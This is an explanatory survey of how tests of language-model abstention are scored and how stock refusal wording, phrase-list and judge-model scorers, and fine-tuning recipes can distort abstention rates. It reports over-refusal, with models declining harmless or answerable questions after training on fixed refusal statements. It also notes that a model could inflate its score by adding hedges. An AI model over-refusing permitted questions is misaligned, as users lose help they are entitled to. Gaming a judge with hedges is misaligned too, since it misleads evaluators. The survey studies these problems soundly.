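# Fixed refusal phrases and genuine uncertainty in tests of language model abstention

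## What abstention is, and why its wording can mislead a test

A language model abstains when it declines to give the answer a question asks for, for example by replying "I don't know". Developers want models to abstain sometimes, because a model that always answers will sometimes invent facts (researchers call this hallucination), and readers often cannot tell these from real ones. Researchers have therefore built tests that question a model and count its abstentions. The count is hard to interpret, since a model may reply "I don't know" because its internal computation reflects that the fact is missing, or because training has made that sentence a likely reply for some other reason.

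One question in SimpleQA, a public set of hard factual questions, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Suppose that three models all reply "I don't know". Model A gives this reply because it lacks the fact, and it would have given the name if it had learned it. Model B reacts to the form of the question. It gives the same reply to nearly any question about an award and a year, including who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1964, which it could answer correctly. Model C gives that reply to 60% of all questions regardless of their content, including what the capital of France is. The three replies to the Rosenblatt question are identical, so a tester can tell the models apart only by asking more questions.

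### Kinds of abstention

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and treat it as a spectrum. At one end the model gives no answer at all. Further along lies partial abstention, where the model disclaims any answer and then offers a guess. Following earlier work, the survey sorts the words that convey an abstention into five types. The model

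- states that it cannot assist;
- refutes the query;
- sets out several perspectives without preferring one;
- answers cautiously, with a disclaimer, because the query seems risky;
- declines to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty.

Only the last of these gives ignorance as the reason. A bare "I can't help with that" gives no reason at all.

The survey also formalises the reasons a system might abstain. The function a(x) measures how far the question x can be answered, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its draft answer y, and h measures how well the question and the draft fit human values. All three run from 0 to 1. The refusal function r(x, y) equals 1, meaning full abstention, if any of them is 0, and equals 0, meaning a plain answer, if all of them are 1. The designer chooses a rule for the cases in between. No chatbot literally runs this idealised function,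 but it is useful here because it shows that several different causes can lead to r = 1 and that the cause can't be recovered from that value alone.

Epistemic abstention occurs when a model does not answer because it lacks the knowledge or information to do so (a low a or c). A safety refusal occurs when a model declines a request because its training or policy marks the request as harmful or disallowed (a low h). The two can look alike, and the requests that call for them may differ by only a name. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of prompts on this principle. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. The right response is epistemic abstention if the person is invented and a safety refusal if the person is a real and sensitive target. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't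 Know"*, argues for scoring safety refusals separately because including them would confound a test of capability.

Epistemic abstention covers both questions that nobody can answer as they stand, because a premise is false or a detail is missing, and questions that have an answer the particular model does not have. Tests often merge the two. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, a large collection of abstention tests, labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so a very hard but solvable mathematics problem counts as answerable even for a model that cannot solve it. The Rosenblatt question also has an answer that Model A does not know, so a benchmark that marks "I don't know" as a failure there penalises Model A for correctly reporting its own ignorance.

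### The decision and the words

The abstention decision is whether a model declines to answer, and the abstention wording is how it phrases the refusal. The same decision can be worded in many ways. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a study of how to make a model give up chosen knowledge, lists 25 templates for a single "I don't know" response, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "I haven't been briefed on that". The same words can also accompany opposite decisions. For example, "I don't know for certain, but I believe it was Michio Sugeno" contains the stock phrase "I don't know" but still answers the question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which asks models about images that do not show the answer, allows for this by giving each reply two labels. One records whether the reply is mainly an attempted answer or some kind of refusal. The other, set independently,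 records whether the reply combines refusal language with a real attempt to answer.

Most tests use only the text of the reply, so they can't observe the decision to abstain separately from its wording. A rule, a classifier or a second model labels the text as abstention or answer, and its errors can depend on the phrasing. The label also depends on how broadly the test defines abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats, or that answer only part of the prompt, which a narrower definition would exclude. A result has a stylistic confound if a change in wording changes or explains the abstention score while the model's recognition of its own uncertainty stays the same.

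### Where the words come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them.

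The first token of a reply often determines whether the model abstains. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) lists only 17 tokens that open abstentions, among them "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". A model might, after any question, give probability 0.6 to an "I" that leads into "I don't know", and 0.4 to the start of an answer. Under sampling at those probabilities, it behaves as Model C. Under greedy decoding, it abstains on every question, so its measured abstention rate rises from 60% to 100% although its knowledge hasn't changed. Because a model generates its reply one token at a time, an experimenter can also forbid listed phrases during generation, a control called phrase blocking.

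Those probabilities come from training. A base model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with the responses they want, which makes the tokens of those responses more probable. Preference training usually follows. People, or a model trained to imitate their judgements, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training shifts probability towards the preferred one.

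Both procedures reward strings of text. Suppose the fine-tuning data pair thousands of obscure questions with the sentence "I don't know". Training can fit these data by linking the sentence to an internal sign of missing knowledge, which produces Model A, but nothing in the data guarantees this. Training can also link the sentence to the surface features of obscure questions, which produces Model B, or fit the data only partly by making the sentence more probable everywhere, which produces Model C.

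### Rates, and what they leave out

The abstention rate is the number of abstentions divided by the number of questions. Suppose Model C abstains on about 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and about 60 of 100 answerable ones. On a test with only the unanswerable questions, it would score about 60% and seem to recognize its own limits fairly well, even though it abstains just as often on questions that can be answered.

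Discrimination is the abstention rate on questions that call for abstention minus the rate on questions that do not. For Model C, it is 60% − 60% = 0. The table compares Model C with two other imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should not | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Random, 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
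| Selective | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

On a test made up only of unanswerable questions, the selective model scores the same as the 60% random one and lower than the 90% random one. Small samples also add noise to the comparison. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of Model C's measured discrimination is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

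Better-designed tests guard against random abstention. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives tool-using models 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one small change that makes it wrong to act, and a model scores only if it handles both correctly. A model that always refuses scores zero. One that refuses at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is 24% for Model C and never exceeds 25%. The best of the 17 models tested scored 59.5%.

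AbstentionBench also mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, but Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. That was reasonable for the models they tested, which they had found seldom abstained on answerable questions. Model C, however, would still score 60% on recall alone.

Psychologists split the same quantities differently, using signal detection theory. H is the abstention rate when abstention is right, F is the rate when it is wrong, and z converts a proportion into standard-normal units. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], with a lower c meaning a greater readiness to abstain. Both random models in the table have d′ = 0, with criteria of −0.25 and −1.28. The selective model has a d′ of about 1.5. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*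 (2026) applied this method to safety refusals and reported that a model's standing instructions shifted its readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Whether the same is true of epistemic abstention needs separate evidence.

Over-abstention means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. The survey's nearest measure is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, which can include questions the model would have got wrong. Measuring over-abstention itself requires the model's answers to the same questions when it cannot abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected such answers by giving GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. Without an option to abstain, it got 637 right. With the option, it got 300 right and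 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. So at least 337 questions it had answered correctly without the option were no longer answered correctly. At most 134 of these became errors, so it abstained on at least 203 questions it had previously got right. Some of those earlier answers were presumably lucky guesses among four choices.

### Four explanations for one reply

A high abstention score has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different about when the abstentions should stop.

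Test designers hope that abstention comes from recognised uncertainty, meaning that the model has some internal estimate of whether it can answer and its reply depends on that estimate. Whether it abstains should then vary with what it actually knows, even between two questions that look alike.

A surface cue in the question can produce much the same score. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier using only the words of the questions in SelfAware, a widely used test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions. The classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question of one kind scores above a randomly chosen question of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Model B could therefore show high discrimination on SelfAware without using its knowledge. On questions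 that real users had asked, some of which rested on false premises, the same kind of classifier scored only 0.59.

Surface cues can predict which questions a particular model will get wrong. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a small text encoder, with 22.7 million parameters and no access to LLaMA-3-8B, to predict whether that model would answer correctly. The encoder reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the ParaRel dataset, mostly by learning which subjects LLaMA was weak in. Its AUROC fell to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different subjects. If a model abstains on every history question because it is generally poor at history, its abstentions will correlate with its errors even though they don't depend on anything specific to each question. Surface cues are therefore the hardest rival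 explanation to exclude, and discrimination alone cannot exclude them.

A model may also abstain because of the prompt's format rather than because it is uncertain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on answerable questions, with a prompt telling them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which ought to make a model more cautious, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models had been right on 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer, so many of the abstentions at 91% must have been on questions they could have answered correctly. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention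 Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, report a related effect from adding "Unknown" to the answer options.

The remaining explanation is that the refusal is a memorised phrase. Training has made a particular string probable, and the model produces it largely regardless of what information it has. Model C is the pure case, and real models are more likely to be mixtures. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to reply with one of ten refusal templates to questions that had caused one type of hallucination. The LLaMA model then refused 82% of the time on further questions of that type, but only 28% of the time on questions that caused another type. This looks more like a set of phrases attached to familiar cases than a general check for missing knowledge.

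The explanations can also be true at the same time, since a model may recognise its uncertainty and express it in a memorised phrase. Uniform wording therefore doesn't show by itself whether a refusal reflects uncertainty. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o could abstain only by outputting the digit 5, so its wording was always the same. Yet the confidence it had shown earlier, when it could not abstain, predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the availability of relevant text or the semantic features of the question did. Varied wording doesn't show whether a model is uncertain either, because a model fine-tuned on the 25 templates in *Distinguishable Deletion* could vary its wording and still decline as indiscriminately as Model C.

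## How scorers count abstentions, and how stock wording inflates the count

A scorer takes the text of a reply, sometimes together with the question, and labels it as an abstention or an answer. Its sensitivity is the share of real abstentions that it labels as abstentions, and its false-positive rate is the share of real answers that it labels as abstentions. Sensitivity here describes the scorer, whereas d′ in signal detection theory describes the model. Researchers have annotators read the replies to determine which abstentions are real, but annotators disagree about some of them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of safety refusals, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies, so no scorer could have matched all the annotators.

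### Matching a phrase list

The simplest scorer is a program that searches each reply for phrases on a list and counts the reply as an abstention if it finds one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a rule like this to evaluate a new decoding method in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*. Such a rule takes very little computation and always gives the same label to the same text, but it misses abstentions that use wording not on the list.

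Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) published their list and a check of its accuracy in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. Their benchmark, SELECT, compares ways of making a model decline questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers. The abstentions therefore come from prompting, fine-tuning or direct changes to the model's internal activity, and have little to do with gaps in the model's knowledge.

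The list has 31 phrases, including "I cannot", "I do not", "must refuse", "illegal" and "not allowed". "I don't know" matches if the program first expands "don't" to "do not". "I'm not sure" doesn't match, and neither does "I'm drawing a blank on that one", one of the 25 templates in *Distinguishable Deletion*. The program can also count a full answer as an abstention. For example, one SELECT question asks for picnic-friendly parks that allow wine, and a helpful reply could easily mention another park where wine is "not allowed".

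To measure these errors, Vasisht and colleagues labelled 1,300 replies by hand and sampled 467 abstentions and 467 answers from them. They compared the phrase list with GPT-4o as a judge, first with instructions alone and then with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The last row of the table shows a modified phrase list, explained below.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Abstentions it caught | Answers it counted as abstentions |
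|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 92.3% | 456 (97.6%) | 61 (13.1%) |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 93.6% | 462 (98.9%) | 55 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 93.5% | 443 (94.9%) | 37 (7.9%) |
| Phrase list with "however" rule | 93.8% | 450 (96.4%) | 41 (8.8%) |

The two methods have nearly the same accuracy but make different errors. The judge had a clearly lower false-positive rate than the phrase list only when it was given examples, and it then missed more than twice as many abstentions. The list's 97.6% sensitivity is probably also due partly to the uniform wording of the replies. One of the SELECT prompts included an instruction to decline with the single word "Abstained", and LLaMA-3.1 used exactly that wording 93% of the time. A phrase list will do worse on models that don't use prescribed wording.

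Phrase matching has had mixed results in other settings. In *There Is More to Refusal*, it agreed with the annotators' consensus on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier trained partly to detect safety refusals. An audit in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found only 4 false positives in 4,500 outputs from a keyword detector. The detector used phrases chosen for the problems the models faced, such as "undefined" and "no solution", but the researchers still replaced it with a rubric applied with a language model's help. Phrase lists have the most trouble with indirect refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, classed about 10% of refusals as implicit.

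A list can also match for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on bias tests, describes a program that searched replies for entries in HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words. The program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in HurtLex, so it flagged every refusal as hurtful.

### Replies that refuse and then answer

Vasisht and colleagues found that the phrase list's false positives included replies that began by declining but then offered information. Typically, the model said that it was abstaining and could not provide the information, then continued with "However, here is some information on...". A phrase list counts such a reply as an abstention because it matches the opening words, regardless of what follows.

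Their fix makes the program check the rest of the reply after it finds a listed phrase. If the rest is longer than 100 words and contains a word like "however" or "but", followed by a word such as "can" or "here" and not by "not", the program relabels the reply as an answer. This removed 20 of the 61 false positives but caused 6 more missed abstentions. Vasisht and colleagues warn that they based the rule on the replies they had examined, and that other models may abstain or comply in ways it does not detect.

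The 100-word minimum makes the rule a poor fit for short factual questions. The earlier example, "I don't know for certain, but I believe it was Michio Sugeno", is only a dozen words long, so it would still count as an abstention under the modified list. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, a reply like this could even count as both correct and an abstention, because a reply was correct if it contained the right answer and an abstention if it contained a listed phrase.

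Judge models can also misclassify hybrid replies, sometimes in the opposite direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety refusals in audio models, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 replies. Of the 314 replies that people labelled safe, the judge labelled 43 unsafe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. The judge's labels reflected the topic of that material. A phrase list would probably have counted these replies as refusals.

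Scorers disagree partly about what counts as an abstention. When a question concerns something that changes over time, AbstentionBench accepts an approximate answer as an abstention if it includes a disclaimer about the model's knowledge cut-off. SELECT would treat a similar reply as an answer. In Moon's study of stated confidence thresholds, switching between two ways of coding replies changed the abstention rate from 20% to 1%. A published abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for scoring replies that combine an answer with a disclaimer.

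### Measuring similarity to reference sentences

An embedding scorer is designed to compare meanings instead of exact words. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Yin, Sun and colleagues built this kind of scorer for SelfAware in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They collected 16 reference sentences, including "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate" and "It is difficult to predict". Their program cuts a reply into short overlapping chunks, compares each chunk with every reference sentence, and labels the reply uncertain if any similarity score exceeds 0.75.

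This allows for some variation in phrasing, so "Nobody knows the answer" could score as an abstention even though it isn't on the list. The threshold sets how much variation is acceptable. In a check on 100 replies, a threshold of 0.75 found 85% of the uncertain sentences with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.95 found only 70%. A threshold of 0.70 found 90%, but about one in ten of the sentences it flagged was not uncertain.

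Those replies came from text-davinci-002, a model in the InstructGPT series. Yin and colleagues had taken all their reference sentences from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT series, so the check measured the scorer's performance on familiar wording. They acknowledge that the scorer may miss uncertainty in other models' replies.

A more basic problem is that the 16 reference sentences cover only some kinds of good abstention. All of them express that something is unknown, disputed or hard to predict. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and the dose depends on its weight, the best reply is to ask how much the dog weighs, which resembles none of the references. "Leopards don't have wings" is a sensible reply to a question about how fast winged leopards fly, but it doesn't resemble them either. The scorer can also count a proper answer as an abstention. "It is difficult to predict earthquakes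 because the stress on a fault is hard to measure" directly answers the question of why nobody can forecast them, but it begins with a reference sentence almost word for word.

AbstentionBench includes false premises, missing details, subjective questions and outdated information. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected embedding similarity for the benchmark because they concluded that similarity to stored sentences could not capture the range of suitable replies.

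### Asking a judge model

AbstentionBench uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge whether a reply abstains. The judge receives the question, the reply and a description of what counts as abstention, and must answer "Yes" or "No". Its prompt describes suitable abstentions separately for each kind of question, so it can accept a request for clarification for one kind and a correction of the premise for another. Adding example replies to the prompt did not improve the judge, but greedy decoding was crucial.

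To validate the judge, Kirichenko and colleagues collected 300 prompts with replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Annotators labelled each reply as a full abstention, a partial abstention or no abstention, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers used half of the examples to develop the judge and half for the final test. The 8B judge reached 88% accuracy, with a precision of 0.86 (the share of flagged replies that were real abstentions) and a sensitivity of 0.83 (the share of real abstentions that it flagged). Llama 3.3 70B also reached 88% accuracy, with a precision of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.75, and GPT-4o reached 89%, with a precision of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.77. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest model because it was cheap to run and had the highest sensitivity.

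Despite these similar accuracies, the judges would produce different abstention rates. Dividing a judge's sensitivity by its precision gives the ratio of replies it flags to real abstentions. That ratio is 0.97 for the 8B judge and 0.80 for GPT-4o. The 8B judge therefore counted about 20% more abstentions than GPT-4o on the test replies, so scores from different judges are not interchangeable.

The AbstentionBench prompt includes the benchmark's own label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a note that the label can be wrong and that the judge should rely mostly on other information. If the judge relies heavily on the label anyway, it will tend to count a borderline reply as an abstention when the question is unanswerable and as an answer when it isn't. This would make the tested model look better at distinguishing the two kinds of question than it is.

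Judges are good at recognizing plain refusals, even when the wording is unfamiliar. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about more than 60,000 invented concepts and chose a judge because the replies varied so much. On 120 replies, the judge agreed with a panel of human annotators at least as well as each individual annotator did. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of impossible programming requests, a judge found every refusal that people had identified among 138 replies and agreed with them on 94% of outcomes. The 94% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers reviewed each case where their label differed from the judge's before finalizing the labels.

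Hedged replies are harder to score. AbstentionBench accepts caveats as a form of abstention, but its judge prompt doesn't specify exactly how much caution turns an answer into an abstention, so the judge has to decide. A model might therefore raise its score under such a judge by adding "I may be mistaken, but" to its answers.

Studies of other kinds of refusal show the same contrast between clear and subtle cases. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three judges to label replies to extracts from court rulings. The judges agreed more closely on refusals (a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) than on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). The researchers did not compare the judges with human experts, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), which concerns requests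 to get around unjust rules, a judge matched two human reviewers closely on whether a model helped, deflected or refused (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93), but much less well on whether the reply engaged with the issue (0.59 and 0.51). The judge tended to mark engagement where the reviewers found none.

Tone affects judges in other tasks as well. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language models assessing interview answers rated hedged answers below confident ones with identical technical content. Guard models, which screen conversations for unsafe material, are also sensitive to how a refusal is worded. The SARSteer judge misjudged replies that continued after a refusal, but that experiment did not vary length separately from content, so it does not show whether length caused the errors.

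The choice of judge matters most when the instructions leave room for interpretation. *Refusal Is Not Scored* had several judge models check the same confirmed refusals for bias. On one dataset, Mistral flagged 1.6% of them, Llama 3.1 flagged 14.3%, and two sizes of Gemma 3 flagged 85.7% and 98.4%. Bias is vaguer than abstention, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they show that a judge needs testing on the exact task it will perform. A judge may also refuse to assess material that looks harmful. Partly for that reason, *Think Before Refusal* (2025), which studied harmless requests that look harmful, used a phrase list followed by human review.

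### How errors change the score

A simple formula connects the rate a scorer reports with the rate at which the model really abstains:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With the SELECT phrase list, sensitivity is 0.976 and the false-positive rate is 0.131. If a model truly abstains on 20% of questions, the observed abstention rate is 0.976 × 0.20 + 0.131 × 0.80, or about 30%. The first term is the share of questions with correctly detected abstentions, and the second is the share with answers wrongly counted as abstentions. A model that never abstained would still have an observed rate of about 13%.

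A second hypothetical model also abstains on 20% of questions, but in words that are mostly missing from the list, so sensitivity falls to 60%. Its observed rate is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.131 × 0.80, or about 22%. The two models abstain equally often, but the observed rate is nearly 8 points higher for the one that uses stock phrases.

A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

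true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The correction works only with error rates that fit the model being tested. If the tester applies SELECT's published rates to the second model, the estimate is 11% instead of 20%, and the correction widens the gap between the models.

Stock wording affects discrimination differently. If the scorer has the same error rates on questions that call for abstention and questions that don't, the false positives partly cancel, and observed discrimination equals true discrimination multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). The selective model in the earlier table has a true discrimination of 50 points. It would score about 42 if it used listed phrases and about 23 if the scorer's sensitivity to its wording were 60%. Model C would still score zero, whichever words it used. So stock wording can make a selective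 model look much better than an equally selective rival, but it can't make a model with no discrimination look selective.

That protection disappears if the error rates depend on the question. Models are more likely to use phrases like "there is much debate" when a question is unanswerable, even if they go on to pick a side. In another invented example, a scorer wrongly flags as abstentions 20% of answers to unanswerable questions and 5% of answers to ordinary ones. A model that answers everything would then show 15 points of discrimination.

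### When a model learns the listed phrases

Training can change a scorer's sensitivity without changing which questions the model declines. Suppose the second model above is fine-tuned on examples that all decline with "I cannot provide that information". It still abstains on exactly the same questions, but now uses wording on the list. Its observed abstention rate rises from 22% to 30%, and a developer could easily report this as an improvement in knowing when to abstain.

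In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) provide evidence that training can bring a model's replies closer to a scorer's list of uncertain expressions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on questions without definite answers, paired with expressions of uncertainty, and on ordinary questions paired with direct answers. They then scored replies by their similarity to the list. When copies of the 7B chat model debated exam questions from the MMLU test, the average similarity was 0.515 without the fine-tuning and 0.610 with it. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from new wording and how much from the model expressing doubt more often.

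A closer match to the list does not always raise the final score. On the main test, which mixed the two kinds of question, that model's F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity) was 0.742 both before and after training. Amayuelas and colleagues measured each model's F1 at the threshold where its two error rates were equal, which would offset some of the effect of the change in wording. The 13B chat model improved from 0.545 to 0.788, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of that came from better decisions and how much from more recognisable phrases.

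A prompt, like training, can teach a model the wording that a scorer counts as an abstention. One prompt used by Yin and colleagues tells the model that it may reply "The answer is unknown" to an unanswerable question. That reply is the first of their scorer's 16 reference sentences. Another prompt gives six worked examples, and all three unanswerable ones end with the same words. Yin and colleagues report that the worked examples improved the davinci model's F1 by 27.96% over asking the question directly, and they suggest that the model gained self-knowledge from them. That may be so, but the examples also taught the model a sentence that the scorer uses to detect abstentions.

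A tester can separate the two effects by hand-labeling a random sample of replies from each model under each prompt, before and after any training, and estimating the error rates separately for each sample. With 100 real abstentions in a sample, the standard error of a sensitivity near 60% is about 5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a difference as large as the invented one between 60% and 97.6%, but too large to detect the difference of a few points between the scorers in SELECT.

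## How training can teach a phrase instead of a judgement

Hand-labelling can show whether training changed how often a model abstains or only how it words its abstentions, but it can't show what the model learned to react to. The usual training method doesn't determine this, because its examples pair a set of questions with a sentence to produce in response, without including the reason for that response.

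### The usual recipe

Developers ask a model questions with known answers and find the ones it gets wrong. They rewrite the training targets for those questions to express uncertainty, then fine-tune the model on the whole set.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this training. Each model answered every training question once. A question went into a "certain" set if the model's answer matched the reference answer, and into an "uncertain" set if it didn't. Each training text contained the question, the reference answer and the line "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. For example, if a model had got the Rosenblatt question wrong, its training text would give the right name, Michio Sugeno, and end with "I am unsure".

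Zhang and colleagues call this padding, because the uncertainty statement extends the target. They also tried replacement, where the statement takes the place of the answer. With padding, the model always gives an answer, and its confidence score is based partly on the probability it assigns to "sure" after the words "I am". The wording never varies, so there are no unusual phrases for a scorer to miss.

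A variant of the method needs no reference answers. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the half of the questions whose answers vary most become the uncertain set. In both versions the labels depend on the model, so a question can be labelled certain for one model and uncertain for another. After labelling, however, fine-tuning uses only the text.

### Two ways to lower the loss

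Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is the average of −log P(token | the text so far) over the target tokens. The loss is low whenever the model assigns those tokens high probability, regardless of the reason.

Suppose half of the targets in a training set are "I don't know" and half are answers, and the untrained model has a 1% probability of beginning an abstention. The average loss at the point where a reply becomes an abstention or an answer is then −½ ln 0.01 − ½ ln 0.99, or about 2.31. The table shows how different kinds of learning would reduce this loss.

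| What the model has learned | Probability of abstaining | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% on every question | 2.31 |
| To abstain half the time (like Model C) | 50% on every question | 0.69 |
| A surface cue that is right 90% of the time (like Model B) | 90% or 10%, depending on the cue | 0.33 |
| Which answers it knows (like Model A) | Nearly 100% or nearly 0% | Nearly 0 |

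Making the opening more probable everywhere achieves 70% of the possible reduction in loss, although the model has learned nothing about which questions to decline. Using a good surface cue achieves 86%. Further training still favours Model A, but only through the small remaining loss, which a model can also reduce by memorising individual training questions.

The loss on an abstention has two parts:

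−ln P(reply) = −ln P(abstain) − ln P(wording, given that the model abstains)

If every abstention in the training data uses the same sentence, the training loss for the wording can fall almost to zero. If the data instead uses 15 equally common sentences chosen at random, that loss can't average less than ln 15, or about 2.7. The loss for deciding whether to abstain is the same in both cases. Varied wording therefore prevents one string from accounting for all the abstentions, but it doesn't directly train the model to abstain on the right questions.

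### Taking the stock sentence out of the training data

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the effect of stock wording in safety refusals. They split each refusal in a safety dataset into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Every version of the data used the same requests, and only the form of the responses changed.

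The main test used harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The table shows the share of these questions that each model answered properly.

| Form of the safety responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Statement and rationale | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Rationale only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |
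| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Varied statements and rationale | 55% | 63% | 48% | 55% |

All four models answered many more harmless questions after training on rationales alone. They remained nearly as safe, complying with at most 6% of requests in either of two harmful test sets, compared with at most 3% for models trained on statements and rationales. The difference isn't due to length, because rationales cut to one sentence were about as long as the refusal statements, and models trained on them still answered 66% to 74% of the harmless questions.

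Adding more refusal statements made the problem worse. When Kim and Kim increased the number of examples containing only a refusal statement from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless questions that Llama answered fell from 46% to 18%. With rationales alone, the share stayed at about 66%.

Even a fixed opening that didn't express a refusal lowered the models' scores. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the rationales, and Llama and Mistral then did about as badly as they had with real refusal statements. Gemma lost 13 points and Qwen only 6. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, one model trained this way thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the same model trained only on the rationales explained how to use epoxy putty. The phrase contains no judgement about harm, but a warning had always followed it in training, so a model that began with it was likely to continue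 with a warning.

Next, Kim and Kim replaced the original statements with 15 phrasings in different styles, from formal to empathetic. The share of harmless questions answered rose 8 to 15 points in three models but did not improve in Gemma. Part of Mistral's gain came from refusing less in general, since its compliance with harmful requests rose from at most 1% to about 10%. All four models still did 10 to 20 points worse than with rationales alone, so varying the wording didn't fix the underlying decision.

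#### Tying refusals to a single word

Another experiment tested whether a model could learn to give a refusal statement in response to a particular word. Kim and Kim chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and made five versions of a training set with 256 harmful requests, one for each word. In each version, the responses to the requests with that word (about 51 requests) began with a refusal statement, and the other responses contained only a rationale. The test had 50 harmless questions for each word.

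Putting the statement on "shoot" requests reduced the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered from 88% to 72%. The share fell from 64% to 52% for "steal" and from 80% to 70% for "drug". The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but only about 6 points of it were specific to that word, because the share also fell to 42% when the statement was on any of the other words.

With 50 questions per word, a difference of 6 percentage points is three questions, so single results are weak evidence. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence, because in all 20 combinations of model and word, the version with stock refusal statements on that word answered the fewest harmless questions containing it, or tied for the fewest. Every version contained the same harmful requests, so the placement of the refusal statements must have caused the difference.

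#### What happens at the first token

Kim and Kim also measured first-token entropy, −Σ p log p over all the tokens that could begin the reply. It is zero if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On harmful requests, Llama's average was 0.04 after training on statements and rationales, and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. On a single request, a value of 0.04 means that one token has over 99% of the probability. On one set of harmless questions containing alarming words, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84. The gap was much smaller on ordinary instructions (0.62 and 0.76).

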